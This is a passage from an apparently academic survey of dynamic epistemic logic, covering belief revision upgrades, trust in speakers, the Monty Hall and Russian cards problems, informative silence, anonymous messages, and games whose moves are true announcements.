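Bob's ranking also determines what else he infers. In an example from Pacuit, Ann and Bob believe that two coins in separate drawers are both heads up. Ann takes the coins to be independent, while Bob thinks they probably match. When they learn that the first coin is tails up, Ann still believes the second is heads up, but Bob now believes it is tails up. The result is the same under all three responses.

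Neither upgrade requires the statement to be true, so both can represent a listener who believes a lie or an honest mistake. Because they delete no worlds, the listener can correct the false belief later. If Bob accepts a lie that there is no dinner and the speaker then admits that there is one, a second upgrade moves the p-worlds back to the front. Neither upgrade can make Bob believe a statement that he knows to be false, since his cell contains no world where it is true.

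Van Benthem and Smets report how the responses compare over an endless series of observations that eventually covers every observable fact. If the observations are all true and the learner starts from a suitable ranking, deletion and radical upgrade can identify the actual world whenever any method can. Conservative upgrade sometimes fails because it cannot remove an old belief. If the series may also contain finitely many errors, all of which later observations correct, only radical upgrade keeps this guarantee, since one error can make deletion discard the actual world. However, some problems require a starting ranking in which the worlds get more and more plausible without end, which the definition of a plausibility model excludes.

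### Beliefs about the situation before and after

Bob's beliefs conditional on a statement are easily confused with his beliefs after hearing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the first as static belief change, because Bob revises his view of a fixed situation. The second is dynamic belief change, where the situation includes Bob's own beliefs, which change as he takes in the statement.

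The two differ for the Moore sentence m = p ∧ ¬B_b p, "there is a dinner and Bob does not believe it". Suppose there is a dinner, and Bob finds the world with a dinner and the world without one equally plausible. Then m is true at the world with a dinner and false at the other.

- Static: both worlds stay in the model. The only world where m is true is the one with the dinner, so B_b(m | m) is true.
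- Dynamic: the announcement of m deletes the world without a dinner. Bob now believes p, so m is false, and he does not believe it.

The Encyclopedia compares static change to looking at a photograph of oneself. Bob learns that at the time of the photograph, there was a dinner and he did not believe there was one. This description of the photograph stays correct whatever he believes now. The AGM rule that one always believes the new statement therefore holds for static change but not for dynamic change.

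When an announcement states a plain fact, Bob's beliefs about other facts after hearing it match the beliefs he already held conditionally on it. Pacuit shows that this does not always hold for beliefs about what other people believe. In one of his models, Ann believes that Bob believes q, and she also believes this conditionally on p. But in one of the worlds she finds most plausible, Bob believes q only because he favours a world where p is false. Announcing p deletes the world Bob favours, so he no longer believes q in the world Ann finds plausible, and she no longer believes that he believes q.

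### Suspecting the speaker

The upgrades represent how far Bob accepts a statement, but not what he thinks of the person who made it. *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision* (Baltag and Smets, 2016) covers both with a single rule, the action-priority update. Agents rank the events in an action model as well as the worlds by plausibility, and the update pairs worlds with events in the usual way. Among pairs an agent cannot tell apart, those with a more plausible event rank higher. If the events are equally plausible, the pairs keep the old ranking of their worlds. Radical upgrade is the case with two events, "φ is true" and "φ is false", where everyone finds the first more plausible.

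Van Ditmarsch uses this rule for a charitable listener, who thinks it most plausible that the speaker is honest, less plausible that she is bluffing, and least plausible that she is lying. Suppose Ann tells Bob that there is no dinner, and beforehand he had no view about the dinner or about whether she knew. His new ranking is:

1. There is no dinner, and Ann is honest.
2. Ann has no opinion and is bluffing, and there may or may not be a dinner.
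3. There is a dinner, and Ann knows it and is lying.

Bob believes there is no dinner. If he then learns for certain that there is one, he concludes that Ann was bluffing. He concludes that she lied only if he also learns that she knew about the dinner.

Ranking events also improves the model of private messages. In the story with the shut door, Amina's only arrow led to "nothing happens", so her beliefs would become inconsistent if she found out that somebody had told Bao about the coin. If she merely finds "nothing happens" the most plausible event, she can discover her mistake and revise her beliefs. Van Benthem and Smets work through a similar case, in which one agent secretly looks at a coin.

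### Partial trust as a probability

Both upgrades make the listener believe the latest statement, however much he has heard against it, unless he knows it is false. In a probabilistic model, a statement can change how likely he thinks something is without making him certain. Suppose a speaker says "There is a dinner" 90% of the time when there is one and 30% of the time when there is not. If Bob initially thinks the chance of a dinner is 50%, hearing the statement raises his estimate to 75%.

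```
  dinner, and the speaker says so       0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
  no dinner, and the speaker says so    0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

  probability of a dinner afterwards    0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75
```

The speaker is three times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, so the statement triples Bob's odds, here from 1:1 to 3:1. If Bob had started at 10%, which is odds of 1:9, he would move to 1:3, or 25%. He would have treated the statement as evidence but still thought there was probably no dinner.

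Van Benthem and Smets give a general rule for weighting pairs of worlds and events. A pair's new weight is the product of three numbers: the prior probability of the world, the probability that the event occurs in that world, and the probability the agent gives to having observed that event. Dividing each weight by the total weight of the pairs the agent cannot tell apart turns the weights into probabilities. The third number matters if, for example, the room is noisy. Suppose the speaker always says either "There is a dinner" or "There is no dinner", and Bob, going by the sound alone, is 80% sure that he heard the first. The remark then raises his probability that there is a dinner from 50% to about 66%, instead of 75%.

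If the speaker never says "There is a dinner" when there is none, Bob's probability rises to 100%, the same result as deletion. If she is equally likely to say it whether or not there is a dinner, Bob learns nothing, and if she says it more often when it is false, his probability falls. No speaker can raise the probability of a listener who starts at exactly 0%. If such a listener hears the statement from a speaker who is never wrong, the rule divides zero by zero, which is the probabilistic form of the collapse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a version of the update by Baltag and Smets that can handle events with probability zero.

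### Where the degree of trust comes from

*A Matter of Trust* (Rodenhäuser, 2014) defines trust in a source as a plan for changing one's mind. Formally, it is a function that takes the listener's current state and a statement from the source, and returns the listener's new state. Deletion and the two upgrades are all such plans.

To compare degrees of trust, one can ask which source makes the other redundant. Rodenhäuser borrows an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who imagines learning that there are tigers in the Amazon jungle from a tabloid, from a serious newspaper, from an article in *Nature*, or by going there and seeing them. Somebody who has seen the tigers learns nothing new from the tabloid, but a reader of the tabloid would still learn something from seeing them. The three responses can be ordered in the same way. After a deletion, neither kind of upgrade by the same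 statement changes anything, and a conservative upgrade changes nothing after a radical one. But a radical upgrade can still change the ranking after a conservative one, as it would in the rain example.

Trust can also depend on the subject. Rodenhäuser's example is a mathematician whom one believes about mathematics but not about organising daily life.

All these methods require the modeller to supply the degree of trust, whether by choosing the upgrade, ranking honesty above lying, or setting the figures of 90% and 30%. The logic then determines what follows. Pacuit points out that a source that says p, then q, then ¬p, then ¬q gives a listener good reason to think it unreliable, but a listener with a fixed upgrade still revises their beliefs every time.

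A partial answer is to treat the speaker's reliability as another unknown, as in the puzzles about knights and knaves. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 10% chance of a dinner. He also thinks there is a 50% chance that Ann always tells the truth and a 50% chance that she says "dinner" or "no dinner" at random. If she says that there is a dinner, his probability for the dinner rises to 25%, and his probability that she is truthful falls to about 17%. Bob's trust now responds to what he hears, but the modeller still has to specify his initial opinion of Ann and how each type of speaker behaves.

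What Ann says may depend on what she wants. If she wants Bob to keep Sunday free whether or not there is a dinner, she will say there is one either way, so her remark should not change his opinion. None of these models can derive that from her interests, which is a task for game theory.

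## Accounting for what speech and silence reveal

If Bob asks Ann whether the food at a restaurant is good, and she replies that the chairs are comfortable, he learns more than what she said. Public announcement logic doesn't capture this, because it only deletes the worlds where the chairs are uncomfortable and doesn't represent Ann's choice to make this remark instead of answering his question.

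The omission comes from assuming that every truth can always be announced. In public announcement logic, the formula ⟨φ!⟩⊤, which means that somebody can truthfully announce φ, is equivalent to φ itself. Van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Pacuit (2007) point out in *Merging Frameworks for Interaction* that the reduction axiom for knowledge depends on this assumption. Under it, Ann could have praised the chairs in any world where they are comfortable, so her remark gives Bob no reason to prefer one such world to another. He also learns nothing from her silence about the food, because the model has no rule for when she would have mentioned it.

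### The Monty Hall problem

The missing information can change a probability. On a game show, a car is behind one of three doors and a goat is behind each of the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host then opens door 3, revealing a goat, and offers to let the contestant switch to door 2.

The model has three equally likely worlds, one for each position of the car. Whether the contestant should switch depends on how the host chose which door to open. We therefore multiply the prior probability of each world by the probability that the host would open door 3 and reveal a goat in that world, just as we would weigh an unreliable speaker's remark. An announcement that the car is not behind door 3 would only delete one world and leave the other two equally likely, giving the contestant no reason to switch, because it leaves out how the host chose the door.

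| Car is behind | Prior | Host must reveal a goat, and picks evenly if he has a choice | Host opens door 2 or 3 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| door 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 |
| door 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 |
| door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that door 1 is right | | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Suppose the contestant picks door 1. A host who must reveal a goat has to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but would open it only half the time if the car is behind door 1. Opening door 3 therefore makes door 2 twice as likely as door 1 to hide the car. A host who opens a door at random might reveal the car, and is equally likely to open door 3 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2. If he reveals a goat there, doors 1 and 2 remain equally likely. What the contestant should conclude from seeing the goat therefore depends on how the host chose the door.

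A host who must reveal a goat may prefer one door to another. Suppose the contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 3 with probability q when the car is behind door 1. If he opens door 3, the chance that the car is behind door 1 is q/(1 + q). A host who opens door 3 whenever he can has q = 1, so opening it leaves doors 1 and 2 equally likely, while opening door 2 would prove that the car is behind door 3. Since q/(1 + q) is never more than 1/2, switching never reduces the contestant's chances with such a host.

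### When the content alone is enough

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, attribute the error to choosing the wrong set of possibilities. Their "naive space" contains only the worlds, here the three positions of the car. Their "sophisticated space" contains every pair of a world and a message that the speaker might send there. Updating in the sophisticated space always gives the right answer. Updating in the naive space gives the same answer exactly when the speaker is equally likely to send the message in every world where it is true, leaving aside worlds with probability zero. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, and use it to decide when they can safely ignore why some of their data are missing.

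The condition works because a message that is equally likely in all the remaining worlds multiplies their probabilities by the same number, leaving their ratios unchanged. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is guaranteed to hold, regardless of the speaker's habits, only if no two possible messages can both be true. The muddy children puzzle meets this requirement because the actual world determines who steps forward.

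The Monty Hall problem does not meet this condition. The host must reveal a goat, so if the car is behind door 2, he is certain to open door 3. The condition for door 3 then requires him to be certain to open it when the car is behind door 1 as well. By the same reasoning, the condition for door 2 requires him to be certain to open door 2 when the car is behind door 1, and he cannot do both.

The mistake is easier to see in the three-prisoners puzzle, which has the same structure. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name another prisoner who will die. Deleting the worlds that the answer rules out lowers a's chance of execution from 2/3 to 1/2, whichever name he hears. Since a knows this in advance, he could reassure himself without asking.

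The random host satisfies the condition because he chooses a door without regard to where the car is, and then shows what is behind it. More generally, updating on content is safe if something unrelated to the facts determines which question the speaker answers, and the speaker then answers it in full.

Outside puzzles, listeners may not know how a speaker chooses what to say. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes update rules for such cases. Sometimes even the list of possible messages is unclear. In an example that Grünwald and Halpern take from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a soldier, Judy Benjamin, is lost, and headquarters tells her by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in one specified half of it. To build the sophisticated space, she would need to know everything headquarters could have said and under what circumstances, and she could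 hardly have listed all that before the message arrived.

### Adding a protocol to the model

The logical repair is to add a protocol to the model, a rule that specifies which statements could have been made in which circumstances. The expanded version of *Merging Frameworks for Interaction* (van Benthem, Gerbrandy and colleagues, 2008) develops this idea. Formally, a protocol is a set of permitted sequences of announcements. If it permits a sequence, it also permits every initial part of that sequence. Different worlds may have different protocols.

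Formulas are now true or false at histories, where a history is a world followed by the announcements made so far. Announcing φ extends a history only if φ is true at that history and the protocol of its starting world permits φ next. An agent cannot tell two histories apart if they contain the same announcements and start from worlds the agent could not tell apart.

Suppose Bob knows that a restaurant is open on Sunday (r) but not whether there is a dinner (d). Ann would mention r only if d is true.

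```
  w: r, d       Ann may announce r
  v: r, not d   Ann may not announce r
```

Ann says that the restaurant is open. In public announcement logic this deletes neither world, because r is true in both. With the protocol, only w has a history in which she says it, so Bob learns that there is a dinner. Van Benthem and colleagues give an abstract example with this structure. A modeller who needs only this remark can get the same result from an action model in which the event "Ann mentions the restaurant" has the precondition r ∧ d.

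The axioms change accordingly. The left column of the table restates the reduction axioms with ⟨φ!⟩ in place of [φ!] for easier comparison.

| Public announcement logic | With protocols |
|---|---|
| ⟨φ!⟩⊤ ↔ φ | ⟨φ!⟩⊤ → φ |
| ⟨φ!⟩p ↔ (φ ∧ p) | ⟨φ!⟩p ↔ (⟨φ!⟩⊤ ∧ p) |
| ⟨φ!⟩(ψ ∧ χ) ↔ (⟨φ!⟩ψ ∧ ⟨φ!⟩χ) | unchanged |
| ⟨φ!⟩¬ψ ↔ (φ ∧ ¬⟨φ!⟩ψ) | ⟨φ!⟩¬ψ ↔ (⟨φ!⟩⊤ ∧ ¬⟨φ!⟩ψ) |
| ⟨φ!⟩K_a ψ ↔ (φ ∧ K_a(φ → ⟨φ!⟩ψ)) | ⟨φ!⟩K_a ψ ↔ (⟨φ!⟩⊤ ∧ K_a(⟨φ!⟩⊤ → ⟨φ!⟩ψ)) |

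The main change, in the first row, is that speakers cannot always announce a given truth, though they can still announce only truths. In the other rows, "φ can be announced" replaces "φ is true". By the last axiom, Bob will know ψ after hearing φ if he already knows that ψ would hold in every case where Ann could say φ. He knows that the dinner is on in every case where Ann could say the restaurant is open, although he does not know that the dinner is on in every case where the restaurant is open.

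With protocols, the axioms no longer eliminate announcements. They can reduce a formula to claims of the form ⟨φ!⟩⊤, but these depend on the protocol, and no formula about what the agents know at the start can replace them. The reduction theorem therefore fails, and so does the short completeness proof that relies on it. Van Benthem and colleagues give a longer proof that the new axioms are complete.

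The law for merging two announcements into one also fails. Many conversations have rules against saying everything at once, so a protocol may permit two short remarks but not the long one that combines them. Van Benthem and colleagues also mention rules to avoid repetition and to let others speak in turn.

If every world has the same protocol, a speaker who can announce φ in one world at a given stage can announce it in every other world where it is true at that stage. Listeners who hear φ then learn only its content. A uniform protocol still limits what speakers can say, but listeners learn more than a remark's content only if the permitted remarks vary from world to world, as Ann's do. Even if Bob knows her rule, he does not know which remarks it permits on this occasion, because that depends on whether there is a dinner.

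This logic deals with possibility, not probability, so it solves only part of the Monty Hall problem. It can represent the host who opens door 3 whenever he can, because if he opens door 2, only the world with the car behind door 3 remains. But it does not distinguish a host who picks evenly between two goats from one who opens a door at random. When either host reveals a goat behind door 3, the worlds with the car behind doors 1 and 2 remain, and the contestant needs the probabilities in the table to choose between them.

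Histories also connect dynamic epistemic logic with the models of time that computer scientists developed in the 1980s. Van Benthem and colleagues prove which of these models repeated product updates can generate under a uniform protocol. Besides meeting some technical conditions, such a model must have agents who always know how many events have occurred, never forget a distinction they could once make, and learn nothing from an event they cannot tell apart from its alternatives.

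### What silence conveys

Silence carries information when a listener knows that the speaker would have spoken if the facts were different. Suppose Ann has promised to e-mail Bob by noon on Saturday if the dinner is off, and her e-mails always reach him within an hour. If he has received nothing by one o'clock, he knows that the dinner is on.

In *Silence*, Goren and Moses (2018) study such inferences in networks of computers that share a clock. In their basic case, the network is reliable and machine j always sends machine i a message at a given time if j does not know φ. If no message arrives by the deadline, i knows φ. Silence then conveys K_j φ, just as j stating φ would. In Ann's case, she must write if she is unsure about the dinner, as well as if she knows that it is off. Without a deadline, Bob could not distinguish her silence from a message that was still on its way.

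This kind of silence can replace a message only in some situations, because Ann must still write in the others. A designer can therefore arrange for messages to be needed only in rare cases. For example, if every machine in a network must report its own faults, then whenever none of them sends a message, they all learn that there are no faults.

The inference is weaker if the sender can fail. If Ann's phone may have broken, Bob can conclude only that the dinner is on or that her phone is broken. Goren and Moses note that this is enough for some purposes, such as when the machines may cancel a task if one of them objects or has crashed.

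Silence from several senders can restore certainty. Suppose at most f machines can fail, and each of f + 1 machines would have sent a message if φ were false, unless it had failed. If none of them sends a message, at least one working machine has stayed silent, so φ is true. Goren and Moses call such a group a silent choir. If Ann and Carol have both promised to write if the dinner is off, and Bob knows that at most one of their phones is broken, he can again infer from silence that the dinner is on. But both women must know whether the dinner is off, which may itself require messages. Goren and Moses prove that, in a network where machines can crash, silence can convey certain facts about a machine's initial state only through a pattern of this kind.

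Goren and Moses apply the result to databases that must agree on whether to carry out a joint transaction. A machine may commit to the transaction only if it knows that all the others voted for it. With ten machines, up to three of which may crash, settling the matter takes at least 12 messages when all vote yes and none crashes. Their method, which uses silence systematically, reaches this minimum in three rounds, while the best earlier method to reach it took 16.

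In all these cases, the silent party follows a rule that the listener knows. When speakers instead stay silent because it benefits them, the listener must first work out what they would gain.

### The Russian cards problem

A listener may also infer the rule from the speaker's aims. A puzzle from the 2000 Moscow Mathematics Olympiad shows how much such an inference can reveal. From seven cards numbered 0 to 6, Anne and Bill each draw three, and Cath gets the last one. Anne and Bill want to tell each other their hands, but Cath hears everything they say and must not learn who holds any card other than her own. All their statements must be true, and they have not agreed on a code beforehand.

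Suppose Anne has 0, 1 and 2, Bill has 3, 4 and 5, and Cath has 6. In the solution that van Ditmarsch (2004), in *The case of the hidden hand*, analyses, Anne announces that her hand is one of these five:

```
  012   034   056   135   246
```

Bill can rule out every hand that contains one of his cards. The hand 034 contains 3 and 4, 056 contains 5, 135 contains 3 and 5, and 246 contains 4. Only 012 is left, so he knows Anne's hand, and therefore that Cath has 6. He would have learned the deal whatever cards he held, because any two hands on the list share at most one card and so together contain at least five of the seven cards. At most two cards lie outside both hands, so Bill's three cards always rule out at least one of them.

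Cath can rule out 056 and 246, which contain her card. Three deals remain:

| Anne | Bill |
|---|---|
| 012 | 345 |
| 034 | 125 |
| 135 | 024 |

For each card from 0 to 5, Anne holds it in at least one row and Bill holds it in at least one other, so Cath does not know who holds any of them.

Bill then announces that Cath has card 6. This tells Anne that he has the other three cards, 3, 4 and 5. Cath learns nothing, because she already knew her own card and had worked out that Bill would know it. The same three deals remain, and it is common knowledge that Anne and Bill know the whole deal while Cath does not know who holds any card except her own. *Lower Bound for the Communication Complexity of the Russian Cards Problem* (2008) proves that no single announcement can solve the puzzle, so two is the minimum.

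Another solution, one of several listed in *Keeping secrets with public communication* (van Ditmarsch, 2002), uses arithmetic. Anne adds up her cards, divides the sum by 7 and announces the remainder, 3. All seven cards add up to 21, a multiple of 7. Bill's cards add up to 12, so he knows that Cath's card plus 15 must be a multiple of 7, which means her card is 6. Cath can only narrow Anne's hand down to 012, 145 or 235, which again leaves her unsure about every card but her own.

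These solutions keep the secret from an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power, whereas much of modern cryptography relies on problems that are too hard to solve in practice. But they only prevent Cath from being certain who holds a card. As *A Distributed Computing Perspective of Unconditionally Secure Information Transmission* (2020) points out, she may still be able to guess the holder with high probability. If Anne is equally likely to make the five-hand announcement with any hand on the list, Cath's probability that Anne has card 0 rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

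### Why the wish to keep a secret matters

Anne does not know which card Cath has, so she has to check that her announcement would be safe whichever it is.

| If Cath has | Anne's hand could be |
|---|---|
| 0 | 135, 246 |
| 1 | 034, 056, 246 |
| 2 | 034, 056, 135 |
| 3 | 012, 056, 246 |
| 4 | 012, 056, 135 |
| 5 | 012, 034, 246 |
| 6 | 012, 034, 135 |

In every row, each card that Cath does not have appears in at least one of the hands and is missing from at least one. Anne needs more than the last four rows, even though she holds 0, 1 and 2 herself, because Cath does not know Anne's hand and can ask with which hands Anne would have been willing to make the announcement.

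Suppose Anne leaves 246 off the list. Cath has 6, so the same three hands remain as before, and she still learns nothing about any single card from the content of the announcement. But if Cath had 0, only 135 would remain and she would know Anne's whole hand. Anne would not have made this announcement if she held 135, because she could not have ruled out that Cath had 0. Cath therefore eliminates 135. The two remaining hands, 012 and 034, both contain 0, so she knows that Anne has that card. Van Ditmarsch shows that similar reasoning gives her the rest of the hand.

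Anne could also try announcing that she has either 012 or none of those cards. Cath, who has 6, cannot tell whether Anne has 012 or 345, so she again seems to learn nothing. But if Anne had 345, she would have had to consider that Cath might have 0. In that case, Cath would know that Anne has neither 1 nor 2, and so that Bill has both. Anne could therefore be sure of keeping the secret only if she had 012, and once Cath realises this, she knows the entire deal. Van Ditmarsch calls this a new type of unsuccessful update. Before Anne speaks, it is true that her announcement will leave Cath ignorant, but Cath learns the cards by taking this fact into account.

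To represent the intention, van Ditmarsch adds it to the content. A safe communication of φ by Anne is an announcement of

K_a φ ∧ [K_a φ!]C(Cath is ignorant)

where "Cath is ignorant" means that she does not know of any card that Anne has it or that Bill has it. By the merging law, this is equivalent to two announcements in a row: that Anne knows φ, and then that Cath's ignorance is common knowledge. The operator C is needed because anything weaker would give Cath something to reason from. Once her ignorance is common knowledge, announcing this fact tells her nothing new.

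What Cath knows about the plan can also matter, because it can make a weaker announcement reveal more. Suppose Anne weakens her statement by adding 245 to her list of five hands. If her hand were 245 or 246, Bill might have 0, 1 and 3, and he could not tell which of the two she had. If everyone knows that Anne's announcement must be enough for Bill to learn her hand, Cath can rule out both. That leaves the same four hands as the list that has just failed, so Cath learns Anne's cards.

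If nobody has fixed the length of the exchange in advance, this argument does not apply, and the six-hand announcement appears to be safe. Van Ditmarsch adds, however, that Cath needs to treat the extra hand as a real possibility only if Anne and Bill could also have completed their exchange from a deal in which Anne held it. Checking whether an announcement is safe may therefore require examining the exchanges that would have followed from other deals.

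### Unsigned messages

Anonymous writers also want to hide their identity. Ågotnes and colleagues model an unsigned message on a blackboard by pairing each world with each agent who knows in that world that the message is true, and so could have written it. An agent cannot distinguish two pairs if the agent could not distinguish their worlds before the message and is the writer in both pairs or in neither. In this model, a message can expose its author even if nobody saw them write it. If you write something that I know only you knew, I know that you wrote it.

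The author of a message can stay anonymous only if there are at least three possible authors. If there are two, each knows whether they wrote the message, and so knows whether the other did. Even three may not be enough. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol all know p but, as far as Ann knows, Carol might not. If Carol did not know p, Ann and Bob would be the only possible authors, and Bob would recognise the message as Ann's. So Ann will not write it if she wants to be certain of staying anonymous.

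The others can work out that Ann will not take the risk. If Carol wrote the message, Bob would know that he had not written it and that Ann would not have dared, so he would identify Carol. Carol therefore will not write it either, and if Bob did, the others would know it was him. None of the three can safely write p on the board, although they all know it.

Ågotnes and colleagues therefore define safety in terms of itself. A statement φ is safe if three agents each know that it is true and that it is safe. Like common knowledge, this expands into an endless list: three agents know φ, three agents know that three agents know φ, and so on. Safety is weaker than common knowledge among a fixed group of three, because the three may differ from one step to the next. Ann can know that a message is safe without knowing which two other people could have written it.

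The effect of an unsigned message depends on what readers assume about its author. If they assume nothing, they learn that one of them knew φ. If it is common knowledge that the author wanted to stay anonymous, they learn that φ is safe, from which they can infer much more about who knows what. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that the message then has the same effect as a public announcement that φ is safe. Afterwards, it is common knowledge that only the author knows who the author is.

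The two-step method from the card puzzle does not work here. It would treat the message as an ordinary unsigned one, followed by an announcement that the author's anonymity is common knowledge. Ågotnes and colleagues give a counterexample with four agents. The message is safe in two worlds of their model, but the ordinary unsigned message also leaves worlds where it is not safe, and these are linked to the safe ones. Anonymity is then not common knowledge in any world, so the second step would wrongly rule out a message that the agents could safely have written.

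Their definition also assumes that readers do not tell each other what they know. If there are exactly three possible authors, the two who did not write the message can identify the third by telling each other that they did not write it.

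## Predicting what self-interested agents will announce

A listener who knows how a speaker chooses her words can learn more than the words state, as Cath could from Anne's wish to keep a secret. Predicting what a speaker will announce involves three separate questions. The first is what she can truthfully say, which depends on what she knows. The second is what she can bring about by speaking, which depends on how her statement would change what the others know. The third is what she will say, which also depends on what she wants and what she expects the others to say. Logicians have used new operators to study the second question and game theory to study the third.

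### What agents can bring about by speaking

Group announcement logic adds an operator ⟨G⟩, where G is a group of agents. The formula ⟨G⟩φ is true if the members of G can each announce something they know, all at once, so that φ is true afterwards. If G is Ann and Bill, the effect is the same as announcing K_a ψ ∧ K_b χ, where Ann chooses ψ and Bill chooses χ. Either can effectively stay silent by choosing something trivial, and agents outside the group always stay silent. Neither ψ nor χ may contain the new operator, since the definition would then be circular.

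Coalition announcement logic has a more demanding operator, ⟨[G]⟩φ. It requires that G can make an announcement after which φ is true, whatever the agents outside G announce at the same time.

*The Undecidability of Quantified Announcements* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and French, 2024) illustrates the difference with two agents. Ann knows whether p is true, Bill knows whether q is true, neither knows the other's fact, and all this is common knowledge.

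| Goal | Can Ann reach it if Bill keeps quiet? | Can she reach it whatever Bill says? |
|---|---|---|
| Bill knows whether p | yes, by telling him | yes |
| Ann does not know whether q | yes, by saying nothing | no, because Bill can tell her |
| Each knows both facts | no | no |

They can reach the third goal together if each says what they know. The two operators differ on the second goal because it requires somebody to stay ignorant. If a goal is a preserved formula, one that deleting worlds cannot make false, then further announcements by outsiders cannot undo it, and the two operators give the same result.

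Van Ditmarsch (2020) reports in *To Be Announced* that, contrary to what had been conjectured, it can make a difference whether the opponents speak at the same time as the group or afterwards. A small model shows how the two cases can differ.

```
  s: not p  ----Bill----  t: p  ----Ann----  u: p
```

At t Bill does not know whether p is true, and at u he does, so he can separate the two worlds for Ann by saying whether he knows. But if somebody announces p first, that rules out s, Bill knows p in both remaining worlds, and no later statement can separate them. An opponent who waits to reply may therefore lose a distinction the reply needed. In *The expressivity of quantified group announcements*, Alechina, van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2022) show that this loss matters less if agents can refer to what was true initially, because group announcements can then express everything that coalition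 announcements can. They also prove that some claims about groups have no equivalent in the coalition language without this addition, and leave the converse open.

An agent can also know that some announcement would achieve a goal φ without knowing which one. Suppose Bill has recorded two football matches and Ann knows both results. He wants to hear one result and not the other, but Ann does not know which. In every world she considers possible, some statement of hers would give him what he wants, so K_a⟨a⟩φ is true. But the right statement differs between these worlds, so she cannot tell which one to make. Van Ditmarsch concludes that an agent in this position is not really able to achieve φ, although the formula seems at first to express that ability.

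The same gap affects the use of these logics for security. A group that can reach a goal through several successive announcements can also reach it through a single joint one, so ⟨G⟩ covers whole conversations. Ågotnes and colleagues write the requirement for a secure exchange between a and b as ψ → ⟨ab⟩(φ ∧ ψ), where φ describes what the two should learn and ψ describes the eavesdropper's ignorance. This formula requires only that suitable statements exist. In the Russian cards problem, Bill needs to hear Anne's announcement before he knows what to say, even though a joint announcement with the same effect exists.

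An algorithm can check whether a group can reach its goal in a given finite model, and this problem is PSPACE-complete. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide whether a formula of either logic is satisfiable only when there is one agent. The 2024 version of the proof corrects an error that Yuta Asami had found in a formula.

The proof again encodes the problem of covering an infinite grid with tiles. Each tile becomes five worlds, one for each side and one for the centre. The first agent cannot tell apart the five worlds of a tile, and the second cannot tell apart the touching sides of neighbouring tiles. Requiring the second agent always to know the colour therefore forces touching sides to match. The new operators also force the worlds to form a grid. If no announcement could remove one world and keep another, the two worlds satisfy the same formulas.

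The same result holds for arbitrary public announcement logic, where the announcement may come from any source. *Satisfiability of Arbitrary Public Announcement Logic with Common Knowledge is Σ¹₁-hard* (2023) shows that adding common knowledge to that logic makes the problem even harder, so that no program could list all the valid formulas.

### A game in which the moves are true statements

*What will they say?* (Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch, 2010) turns an epistemic model into a game by giving each agent a formula as a goal. The goals are common knowledge. Each agent simultaneously chooses a statement she knows to be true, then gets 1 if her goal is true after the joint announcement and 0 otherwise.

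Their main example has three worlds, which can be illustrated with a story about job offers. Ann and Bill work in the same office, and it is common knowledge that at least one of them has an offer from a competitor. Let p_A stand for "Ann has an offer" and p_B for "Bill has an offer".

```
  t: p_A, not p_B  ----Ann----  s: p_A, p_B (actual)  ----Bill----  u: not p_A, p_B
```

Ann does not want Bill to know whether she has an offer unless she knows whether he has one. Bill has the same goal with the roles reversed. In the actual world, s, each can either disclose the offer or say nothing informative. The table gives Ann's payoff first.

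| | Bill says nothing | Bill discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Ann says nothing | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Ann discloses | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. This game has two equilibria, one where both players disclose and one where both say nothing. If only one player discloses, that player's goal fails.

However, neither player knows that s is the actual world. As far as Ann knows, it may be t, where Bill has no offer and so cannot truthfully claim one. Equilibrium analysis normally assumes that the players know which game they are playing. Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch therefore let each player choose a rule that fixes what to say in every world, with the same statement in worlds the player cannot tell apart. Ann can disclose or keep quiet when she has an offer, and likewise when she has none, so she has four possible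 rules. Bill also has four.

The next table counts in how many of the three worlds each goal comes true, again with Ann's number first. Asterisks mark the equilibria.

| Ann speaks | Bill never speaks | Bill speaks only if he has no offer | Bill speaks only if he has one | Bill always speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 2, 2* | 3, 2* | 2, 1 | 3, 1 |
| only if she has no offer | 2, 3* | 3, 3* | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
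| only if she has one | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2* | 3, 2* |
| always | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3* | 3, 3* |

Telling everything and saying nothing are both still equilibria, along with six other pairs of rules. Whatever Bill does, Ann does at least as well by never speaking as by following any other rule, so never speaking is what game theorists call weakly dominant for her. The same is true for Bill. Yet each reaches the goal in all three worlds if both always speak, and in only two if neither does. When neither speaks at t, for example, Bill can work out that Ann has the offer because he has none, but she remains unsure about him.

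Adding up the worlds in this way treats them as equally likely, so the equilibria are the same as those of a Bayesian game, the economists' standard model of players with private information. A player with m cells has up to 2^(m−1) statements available in each world, and therefore up to 2^(m²−m) rules. Anne in the Russian cards problem could hold any of 35 hands, so the number of her possible rules has 359 digits.

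### When telling everything is the best choice

Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch prove that if an agent's goal is a preserved formula, telling everything she knows is weakly dominant. They call such goals positive. Examples include knowing whether q is true and having Bill know whether q is true.

The proof holds the other agents' statements fixed and compares the model after an agent's fullest possible statement with the model after any weaker one. The fullest statement removes every world that the weaker one removes, and possibly others. Deleting worlds cannot make a positive goal false, so if her goal is true after the weaker statement, it is also true after the fuller one, and she never does worse by saying more. She also knows what her fullest statement is, since it is the same in all the worlds she cannot tell apart. If every agent has a positive goal, then all of them telling everything they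 know is an equilibrium.

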